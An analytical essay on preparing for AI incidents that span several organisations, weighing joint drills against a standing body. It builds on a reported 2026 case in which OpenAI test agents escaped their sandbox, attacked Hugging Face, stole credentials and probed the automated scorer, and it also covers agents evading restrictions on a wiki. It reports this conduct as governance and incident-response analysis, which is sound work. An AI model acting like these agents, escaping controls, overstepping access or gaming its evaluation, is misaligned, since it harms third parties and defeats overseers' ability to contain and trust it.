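# Whether AI incidents that span several organisations need joint drills or a new standing body

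## The choice between joint drills and a standing body

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or misuse causes harm or nearly does. Many incidents stay inside one company, whose engineers find and repair the fault. A *shared incident* is one that takes two or more independent organisations to detect, contain or repair. Those organisations can prepare by agreeing on procedures and rehearsing them together, or they can rely on a permanent body with its own staff and authority. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about how much of each is needed.

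Suppose that an AI developer is testing several hundred agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and some of them escape onto the internet. A software-hosting company notices a stranger using an employee's password, a cloud provider notices a customer renting far more machines than usual, and the developer notices only that its test is producing odd scores. The hosting company can lock the intruder out but cannot switch off the agents, and the developer, which could, does not know that they have escaped. The cloud provider holds the records that connect the intrusion to the escape but has no reason to send them to anybody. All three have competent security teams, but no one is in charge of the overall response. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took several days to realise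 that the agents were its own, according to Jen Easterly's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026).

The three companies in the example lack an *indicator*, a technical trace such as an address, account or credential that lets two organisations recognise that they face the same incident. They also lack an *incident lead*, the person or organisation entitled to set priorities for all responders during a shared incident. The lead need not own any of the affected systems, but the other responders must have agreed beforehand that the lead may decide which server to isolate first and which evidence to keep.

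A *joint drill* is a rehearsal in which staff of several organisations practise responding together to an invented incident. In a *tabletop exercise*, participants talk through their decisions without touching live systems. In an *operational exercise*, they use their real contact channels, tools and staff, which exposes problems such as a dead telephone number or an expired login. Exercises inside a single company do not count as joint drills. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that OpenAI holds some of these, citing a spokesperson who told Axios that the company's teams work through different potential scenarios. Such exercises may improve OpenAI's own decisions, but they cannot show whether its cloud provider would answer a call.

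A drill rehearses a *pre-agreed procedure*, a written rule that the organisations accept before any incident and that sets out who does what, when and on whose authority. The drill should produce an *after-action report*, the written findings of a drill or a real response, with corrections, owners and dates.

A *standing body* is a permanent organisation with its own staff, budget and mandate that acts between and during incidents. This excludes a committee of company employees that meets every quarter, which may have a mandate but has no staff of its own, and a security consultancy on retainer, which has staff but no mandate.

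### Arrangements between the two

The two options overlap, because a standing body may organise drills and a regular series of drills usually needs somebody to organise it. The table sets out six arrangements, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Arrangement | What the organisations set up | What it adds during a shared incident | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list | Names and numbers that work at any hour | Someone to call | Whether the person who answers may agree to anything |
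| Signed procedure | A pre-agreed procedure that names an incident lead | Authority to act without negotiating first | Whether it works with real people and systems |
| Yearly drill | A rehearsal and an after-action report | Practice, and a list of known faults | Who corrects the faults in the months between |
| Small secretariat | A few employees who maintain the lists, procedures and drills | Current documents and a convenor | Technical help |
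| Information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) | A standing body through which an industry's members exchange security warnings | Earlier matching of indicators | Power over members who do not cooperate |
| Body with powers | A standing body that can by law demand data or order a shutdown | Decisions that bind the unwilling | Whether its staff understand the systems well enough |

The United States and China are at the top of this table. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses the incident line on AI risk that US officials announced before the September summit between the two countries' presidents. Such a line gives each side someone to call but leaves most other questions unsettled.

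The important step in the table is from the yearly drill to the secretariat, where preparation becomes somebody's main job. A secretariat of any size counts as a standing body if it convenes the responders when an incident breaks out, but not if it only looks after documents. *Mutual aid*, an agreement to lend staff or equipment to another organisation in an emergency on terms agreed beforehand, can accompany any of the six arrangements in the table. It gives organisations access to scarce specialists without employing them permanently.

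### Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response

Proposals for a new body often don't make clear which job it would do. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers. Its brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes three activities that people tend to treat as one.

Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It depends on trust and usually happens before any particular incident. In March 2025 the Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, can describe it to the other members before anyone uses it to cause harm.

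Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. Information goes only from the reporter to the authority, and the law usually requires the report. For example, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

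Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident, limiting its effects and recovering from it. In the example above, the hosting company would revoke the stolen password, the developer would halt the agents, and the cloud provider would freeze the rented machines without wiping the evidence on them.

A body that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another. Sharing requires candour, and the Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. Its slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology two days later accordingly state that the Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. The members' agreement lets them use shared information for incident response, but the brief describes that use as strengthening response plans in advance, so the agreement is not a response arrangement.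 Sharing has so far involved six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) but not Hugging Face.

An authority that receives reports has a different weakness, because it may learn of incidents too late. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) checked whether their own escalation framework would have caught ten incidents, and compared its criteria with existing law. They found that most legal triggers require confirmed harm. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. Only one SB 53 trigger, for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, applies without confirmed harm. The EU AI Act's categories of serious incident also require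 harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. By the time such a duty applies, responders may have lost the hours in which they could have limited the damage.

Gomez and colleagues also found that the AI rules treat each incident separately, whereas the EU's rules for financial firms require them to add together incidents with the same root cause. Their examples are harms that build up from many smaller cases: millions of faked images of people who had not consented, and signs of psychological risk among about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users. The same gap probably matters for incidents that span several companies, since each company sees only part of the incident and may judge it too small to report.

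Even a timely report achieves little if the recipient cannot act on it, as the Forum points out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) extends this point, arguing that reporting laws in the EU, California and New York presume a recipient that can trace an incident to its source, contain it and repair the damage, but that none of them specifies this work.

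The Forum's members would have to file many of these reports, so they have an interest in the narrow definitions and unhurried deadlines it prefers. The three-way distinction is still sound. The Forum's account of response is less helpful for shared incidents, because it assigns the lead mainly to "the affected developer", in the singular. Someone else has to start the response when several organisations are affected or when the developer does not yet know it is involved.

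### Three positions

Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, argues in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* (apparently first published in TIME) that governments already have the legal tools and only need to agree how and when to use them. He cites health regulations that let the World Health Organization declare a global emergency, nuclear treaties that require rapid notification, telecommunications agreements that clear the way for emergency satellite equipment, and cybercrime conventions with 24-hour contact points. Drawing on these precedents, he proposes a playbook with common triggers, a severity scale, secure means of communication and a list of containment measures. The triggers would include suspected AI involvement, so officials would not have to wait for forensic proof.

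Others reach similar conclusions. Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, writes in the Oman Observer that an early-warning mechanism would need no new agency or statute. She proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials that reports to one accountable person in the White House. Chatham House, a London policy institute, finds that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than create new ones. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment on phasing down certain refrigerant gases, which governments could adopt fairly quickly because a full draft had been ready for years. This is good evidence about how treaties are made, but much weaker evidence about how to stop an intrusion overnight.

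Truby objects to building a new agency, but his position leaves room for permanent staff in existing ones. The World Health Organization is itself a standing body, and he wants a named global co-ordinator, a home within the United Nations, a 24-hour contact point in every country, and joint exercises. He also asks governments to review whether their emergency powers cover AI infrastructure at all, so by his own account it is partly an open question whether those powers are sufficient. Easterly's agency had already brought rival companies together to plan joint defences, and she says the effort lacked a regular rhythm and consequences.

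The opposing argument is that authority and capacity should be put in place first, and it takes humanitarian relief as its model. After a poor international response to the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, relief organisations developed the cluster system, which gives each field of work, such as shelter, health or telecommunications, a lead agency. The lead agencies keep capacity ready, follow standard procedures, and know the governments and other responders before a disaster. On this view, a plan without such capacity assigns tasks to people who may be unable to perform them. AI would make the problem worse because agents can act in minutes and the first signs may look like an ordinary outage. Many sectors also depend on the same few model and cloud providers, so a single fault could have everyone calling the same experts at once.

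The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) objects that the California and New York laws provide continuing oversight but no emergency mechanism. NUS's *We Can't Wait for an AI Crisis Before Taking Action* goes further and calls for an international agency, which a coalition of willing states could start without waiting for a universal treaty.

The relief model supports this view only in part. Assigning a lead does not require a new organisation, because an existing agency can take the role. Relief agencies also get frequent practice because disasters are frequent, whereas specialists who handled only shared AI incidents might go long periods without one. Chatham House points out that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. Even a fully staffed public body would need their cooperation, on terms settled beforehand.

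**Organisations could write procedures first, then hire where drills show a gap.** They would start with the cheap steps and use them to find out which expensive ones they need. Mengesha and colleagues come closest to this view, although they write about governments and do not make hiring depend on drills. They set out to rate 65 government capabilities against 28 crisis scenarios, asking among other things whether a state could improvise each capability in time and whether anything could replace it. In a pilot covering 13 of the 65, coordination ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They therefore recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking existing networks of trust with companies and allied regulators, both of which cost relatively little.

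Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often each capability would stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions would do so in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing deployed models in 32 per cent. All but one of the 13 capabilities needed preparation in advance. The team treats these results as illustrations because they rest on its own ratings, with at most two for each capability. Still, they suggest that good procedures could bring the right people together quickly but leave them without the means to contain the crisis.

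Drills also have a practical limitation, because they expose only the gaps their designers thought to test. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that developers could give government bodies the failure scenarios from their own hazard analyses for use in tabletop exercises, which would partly address this. NDTV reports that several industry insiders told Axios a major incident could come within six to twelve months. Anonymous predictions are weak evidence, but if this one is right, there is little time to run several rounds of drills and even less to found an agency.

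### What evidence would separate them

A list of existing arrangements would not settle the choice between joint drills and a standing body. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, checks whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have coordination arrangements, and whether they have held AI exercises or handled real incidents since 2024. Those are sensible things to count, but a plan can exist for years without helping anyone respond faster.

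Speed of contact is the easiest thing to measure. It is the time from the first detection at any organisation until people with authority at all the affected organisations are talking to each other. If a contact list and a signed procedure put them in touch as quickly as a permanent duty desk would, the case for planning ahead with existing powers is stronger. If the list goes out of date between drills, at least a secretariat seems necessary.

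Containment is harder to judge because the cause of a delay matters as much as its length. When responders lose hours arguing over who may decide, they need a better procedure. But a procedure cannot supply the skills to trace the agents or the power to compel a provider to cut them off, which responders may lack even when they agree at once.

The remaining test is whether organisations act on the lessons of a drill, measured by the share of corrections in the after-action report that their owners complete by the agreed date. If the same fault recurs across drills because everyone responsible for fixing it has another job, that is a strong argument for permanent staff, even if contact and containment are improving.

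Few AI incidents have spanned several organisations, so much of the evidence has to come from other industries, and it has two weaknesses. First, organisations that train often or maintain a standing body may also be richer or better run, which may explain their results more than the training or the body does. Second, some of the best-documented emergencies, in tunnels and at oil wells, had a *single physical bottleneck*, meaning one place or installation through which the hazard had to pass, so all responders worked on the same object. Copies of an AI agent can run in several companies' data centres at once, and responders may first have to find out which companies are involved.

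## What a shared AI incident demands of the organisations involved

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither company knew at first that the other was dealing with the same problem. Both have since published dated accounts, so readers can follow the response closely and ask where a contact list, a rehearsed procedure or a permanent analyst would have saved time.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and ran the test in an environment that should have had no open internet access.

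### The response, day by day

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the breach. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a shared service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes both episodes and gives the times of the main events to the minute in UTC.

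On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity brought down Artifactory, the software-package service they were using as a message board. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw, and on 7 July the tests resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanies the report, the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or its significance.

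The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and took the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face could recover dates from 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The company's reconstruction, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions and starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, dates the intrusion itself to 11 to 13 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf.

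Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them or who was running them.

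OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, but the later technical report gives 17 July, which is the safer date. Wolf told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July. These accounts are compatible if Hugging Face handled the earlier message as a routine customer enquiry, though that is a guess.

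At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. Responders saw no connection with Hugging Face. At 17:37 they began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Early on 20 July they disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

Later on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account on an outside storage service, which the report calls Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach, and that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. The companies now had three matching indicators. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said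 so publicly on 21 July.

| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert, 27 June | First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| First secrets taken, 11 July, 04:38 | Last recovered action, 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days 10 hours |
| Last recovered action, 13 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI's customer enquiry, 17 July | 1 day |
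| OpenAI's customer enquiry, 17 July | Match between the two investigations, 20 July | 3 days |
| Last recovered action, 13 July, 14:14 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 5 days 22 hours |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | First test runs stopped, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Match, 20 July | OpenAI's public statement, 21 July | 1 day |

Contact took about seven days from Hugging Face's detection of the attack, which the company dated to "earlier this week" in its disclosure, probably meaning 13 July. It took 23 days from OpenAI's alert of 27 June. If the enquiry of 17 July counts as contact, the first figure falls to four days, but nobody was yet discussing where the attack had come from.

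The delay mattered because Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. By 14:43 on 19 July, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, they were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the monitoring tool. If the companies had made the match on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before this happened.

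### Whether a contact list would have been enough

The companies were in touch by 17 July but did not understand the incident until 20 July, so a lack of contact details was not the only obstacle. OpenAI had first asked whether the breach affected its data, which was a sensible question for a customer but could not reveal that OpenAI was the source. On 20 July it asked for help revoking specific credentials, and the companies discovered the connection only as a by-product of that request.

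A better contact list might have helped a little. With one, OpenAI's security team could have contacted Hugging Face's on 16 July, instead of OpenAI enquiring as a customer a day later. Hugging Face might also have called OpenAI, if its analysts had already noticed the name of OpenAI's server in the logs. By 16 July they had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and extract indicators from them, but it is unclear whether those indicators included the server name or whether anyone had recognised it.

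That uncertainty also limits what anyone can claim for a rehearsed procedure. Suppose the two companies had agreed to exchange indicators whenever either disclosed a serious intrusion. OpenAI would then have received Hugging Face's list by 17 July. If the server name was on it, OpenAI's staff could have recognised it without forensic work, and the match could have come three days earlier. If Hugging Face found the name only later, the procedure would have saved less time, although the storage account, which the agents had been using since 9 July, might have provided the match instead.

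A permanent analyst who received indicators from many companies might have been faster still. The analyst could have seen the server name before Hugging Face published anything, and could have called OpenAI between 13 and 16 July. But Hugging Face would have had to send its findings while still containing the intrusion, and OpenAI would have had to take the call seriously. The analyst would probably not have learned of the 27 June alert or the 4 July outage, because OpenAI treated both as internal matters. Most of the legal reporting triggers that Gomez and colleagues examined depend on confirmed harm, so they would not have required OpenAI to report either event.

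A contact list would therefore not have been enough in this case. A rule on what to exchange was more likely to have led to an earlier match, and it would have required no permanent staff, as long as someone at each company knew the rule and used it under pressure.

### Detecting the problem and reaching the right person

Before the breach, OpenAI staff noticed the agents' behaviour in May, June and July, but the people who saw it did not stop the tests for good, and what they knew did not reach everyone who needed it. The responders to the 27 June incident had identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of the next incident apparently did not know the board existed.

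A list of outside contacts would not have changed this, but a rule that made stopping the default might have prevented the breach. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June the alert was genuine and the responders knew it, so the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

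Pausing would not have been enough, though. The tests did stop in early July, but the agents regained internet access within a day or so of the restart. Responders had closed the flaw they knew about without dealing with the agents' habit of cooperating and looking for other flaws. A useful procedure would also have to set conditions for restarting, including who must agree. OpenAI's plan includes approving restoration among the decisions for which it will assign responsibility.

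OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after using this incident to improve its monitoring methods. The system might do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before.

Hugging Face had a different problem, because the intruders moved through its systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that round-the-clock staff inside the company matter more for detection than an outside analyst, who would see the company's internal signals only if it shared them. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, but its on-call staff responded on those days, so the decisions there seem to have mattered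 more than the staffing.

### Containing the agents and preserving the evidence

Hugging Face and OpenAI contained the incident in different places and on different dates. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its own systems by 13 July. OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by 20 July. It reported that all work with the family of models behind the attack was shut down by 23 July, then stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

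Some of this time went into locating everything that was running. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders halt tests across the company by type of task or agent. Neither a written procedure nor an analyst at another organisation can make up for the lack of such tools. An operational exercise could have revealed the problem by timing staff as they tried to stop every run of a particular test.

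The companies handled *revocation*, the cancelling of stolen credentials, without depending much on each other. Hugging Face had cancelled those it knew about by 16 July, so OpenAI's request four days later made no difference for at least two of them. Credentials issued by others were harder to deal with. On 12 July the agents had taken dozens of keys to third-party services from Hugging Face's servers. A contact list could well have helped get these keys cancelled sooner, because only the service that issued a key can always cancel it, and Hugging Face may not have known whom to call at each service on a Sunday.

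The match was possible because OpenAI's responders preserved evidence. They removed the agents' files on the outside storage service from public view, but they also saved copies, which included the Hugging Face credentials. A hurried clean-up could have destroyed those credentials, and OpenAI would then have had no reason to call. This supports rehearsing a rule to copy files before deleting them, because people under pressure to contain an attack are likely to delete first.

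Hugging Face's analysts first tried to examine the attack logs with leading commercial AI models, but the providers blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and kept the logs and stolen credentials on its own machines. AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days, but its disclosure does not estimate how long the filters delayed the work.

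A provider could offer mutual aid by agreeing in advance to give verified responders fuller access to its models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the companies had connected the two incidents. An earlier agreement could have shortened the forensic work. However, Hugging Face recommends that organisations have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, which would not require any provider's approval and would avoid sending live credentials to another company during a breach.

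### Warning others and informing governments and the public

On 28 July, eight days after the match, OpenAI (2026) updated its 21 July statement to disclose that the agents had also accessed four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face as part of the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI was still notifying service owners at the time of the update.

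Those owners had reason to want an earlier warning. The storage account had been in use since 9 July, and the agents had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure. A permanent analyst would probably have helped more with these warnings than with most of the other tasks. One person could have collected the services' names from both investigations and contacted each one while the companies' responders worked on their own systems. But the analyst could not have warned anyone before OpenAI or Hugging Face found the relevant entries in its logs.

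The government received at least half of the information early. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, and Satter and colleagues found that Hugging Face called the FBI before hearing from OpenAI about the agents' role. They could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation. OpenAI's technical report gives no date for when the company informed any public authority. An official who had only Hugging Face's report would have needed either the technical skill to trace the server name or a matching report from OpenAI.

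The public could not easily reconcile the two companies' first accounts. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that they described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI did not say how long its agents had had access. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report, published on 27 July, with the short update OpenAI added a day later.

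OpenAI's first statement also gave a flattering impression of how the company had learned of the incident. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which was true of the activity on its own network. But the later report shows that the alert of 19 July did not point to Hugging Face and that the connection emerged from the exchange on 20 July.

Publishing early was still reasonable. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends the caution of Hugging Face's first notice, which reported limited access and left open whether the breach had affected partners or customers. A pre-agreed procedure would not have made the facts available sooner, but it could have required the companies to publish a shared list of dates once they had connected the incidents. OpenAI has since proposed its own disclosure framework, and the details of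 such rules should be settled when the procedures are written.

### Learning from the incident

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

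METR and Redwood's work changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were searching for the answers to their test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood found the agents could already produce the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept their solutions as honest. Outsiders could hardly have found this out without access to the agents' reasoning.

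OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts and asked them to consider only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, the handling of the outage, and everything that passed between the companies from 16 to 21 July. The account of the response therefore comes mainly from the companies themselves, with some support from Reuters' sources. OpenAI told Reuters that its article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

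The news site Breached.company reports that METR and Redwood worked on site and without payment, which would remove one reason to doubt their independence. But OpenAI still chose the period covered and supplied the records. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), a study of how the agents organised themselves, adds that the full transcripts are still not public and that the investigators warned their automated analysis might overstate the agents' coordination.

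Existing organisations can also spread the lessons quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for heads of corporate security, came out on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's public statement, and hundreds of security chiefs had already reviewed it. An industry body with an established network is better placed to do this than two companies in the middle of an investigation. However, the post-mortem appeared on the same day as Hugging Face's technical timeline and a month before OpenAI's report, so it could not have included most of what is now known about OpenAI's missed warnings.

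A standing body would improve on this mainly if it had the power to demand records for the whole period, including records of the company's decisions. Having staff would not by itself give it that power. Companies also have legal reasons to be careful. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week its report appeared, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. Such requests protect evidence but may also make companies less willing to describe their mistakes to one another.

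### Three other incidents in 2026

In the Hugging Face breach, a capable victim found the intrusion within days. Other cases lacked this advantage, and much less is known about the response to them.

One case concerns a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the provisional account, an OpenAI system gained access in June, OpenAI discovered this in August, and notice followed in September. Discovery therefore took between one and three months, and notice came between one and sixty days after that. Once OpenAI knew which portal its system had entered, it did not need to match indicators with an unfamiliar organisation. A contact list could have sped up the notice if OpenAI did not know whom to tell, and a procedure with a fixed deadline could have done so if OpenAI was deciding whether to tell anyone. Neither would have shortened the delay before discovery, which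 was probably longer and depended on OpenAI's monitoring or the portal's own security staff.

Another group of breaches happened during tests that involved Irregular, an outside contractor. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The tests went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest case at least three months after it happened.

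A contractor adds another organisation between the developer and the victim. Either the contractor or the developer may hold the logs, and each may assume that the other is watching. They should agree in advance which of them stops a test and which calls the victim. A contractor that works for several developers might also serve as a common checkpoint, depending on how much of their testing passes through it.

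The third case began in May, when OpenAI agents doing web research started editing DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only about twenty edits in the previous ten years. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. According to Simon, they left around 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names they had chosen themselves, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The Nightingale Collective, a group of outside investigators, reconstructed what had happened but could not determine whether the agents were in training or under evaluation.

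Anyone watching such a quiet site could have noticed thousands of edits without advanced forensics. The operators of a dormant wiki are unlikely to belong to an ISAC or join drills with AI developers, and they would have struggled to guess which company to contact. For victims like this, a permanent analyst who accepts reports from anyone could make more difference than in the Hugging Face case. A developer's contact list might also help if the company published an address for such reports and somebody read them.

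The table compares the four cases. A dash means too little is known to judge. The last column gives the measure that seems most likely to have moved the date.

| Task | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal | Tests involving Irregular | Wiki | Most promising measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July; Hugging Face found the intrusion around 13 July | Access in June, discovery in August | Anthropic's tests went back to April | Activity began in May; outsiders reconstructed it | Monitoring by the developer, with a rule for stopping and restarting tests |
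| Reach the right person | OpenAI's earlier findings did not reach the leaders of the July response | – | Unclear whether the developer or the contractor was watching | Operators had no obvious company to call | Rehearsed procedure; public contact address for outsiders |
| Match indicators | 20 July, three days after first contact | Probably unnecessary once OpenAI had found the access | – | Outside investigators pieced the activity together | Procedure for exchanging indicators; analyst where victims are outside any agreement |
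| Contain | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI from 19 July, with a last model version on 29 July | – | – | – | Shutdown tools, tested in an operational exercise |
| Revoke credentials | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI's request on 20 July | – | – | – | Contact list that includes the services issuing them |
| Preserve evidence | Saved files revealed the match | – | – | – | Rehearsed rule to copy before deleting |
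| Warn third parties | OpenAI was still notifying services on 28 July | Notice in September | – | – | Permanent analyst, supported by a contact list |
| Inform governments and the public | Law enforcement and public by 16 July; OpenAI's statement on 21 July | – | Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July | – | Procedure with deadlines and an agreed list of facts |
| Learn | Company reports; METR and Redwood's review of 7–13 July | – | – | Nightingale Collective's reconstruction | Standing body with access to records of the response |

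## Writing the procedures in advance

OpenAI and Hugging Face spent several days in July 2026 working out questions that a procedure agreed in advance could have settled, such as which technical details to exchange. Most clauses of such a procedure involve a trade-off, and the organisations have to make it before they know what kind of incident they will face.

In January 2025 CISA, the US cyber agency that Easterly used to lead, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, drawing on exercises with AI companies. The playbook covers attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. It gives companies a checklist of what to send CISA and describes how the agency will respond, which may include analysing the information and warning others. Companies take part voluntarily and report to CISA rather than to one another. The playbook is useful for writing the clauses on exchanging information,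 but it does not establish who directs several companies at once.

Israeli and Jordanian emergency experts wrote a joint procedure for earthquakes, which shows that organisations with difficult relations can agree on a text. Simon, Aharonson-Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-border emergency coordination and communications using social media*, drew on a literature review and divided the procedure's subject into six categories and 30 sub-categories. In November 2012, according to *The Race to Save Lives*, responders from both countries tested the procedure on a university campus in Beersheba, in two mixed groups of eight. Simon reports that the group using social media found 95.45 per cent of the simulated casualties, while the group using only conventional methods found 86.36 per cent. These percentages would fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may have been two people.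 Because the exercise compared two ways of communicating, it provides little evidence on whether a joint procedure is better than none.

Simon, who co-wrote that procedure, argues that AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators need a similar one, written by consensus. He wants it to include a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence and terms for independent access to that record. The comparison is weaker when a developer causes the incident, because a developer whose agents have escaped has reasons to keep quiet that an ambulance service responding to an earthquake does not. *Regional Cross-border Disaster Collaboration* (Rinaldi, 2022), a student thesis based on twelve interviews, examined a later procedure between Jordan, Israel and Palestine. The neutrality of the project and of the people running it was one of three factors that made agreement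 possible. AI companies might likewise find it easier to accept a draft from someone other than the largest developer.

### The trigger

The trigger is the condition that obliges one signatory to call the others. Drafters can tie it to confirmed harm, to a specified event whether or not harm follows, or to suspicion alone. Waiting for confirmed harm produces few false alarms but delays the call.

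A trigger's wording matters as much as its threshold. OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a German-language wiki but did not disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company later explained that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode does not fit neatly into the EU code's categories of security breach and serious harm either. A trigger such as "an agent has acted on another organisation's system without permission" would have covered the wiki incident without anyone first having to decide how serious it was.

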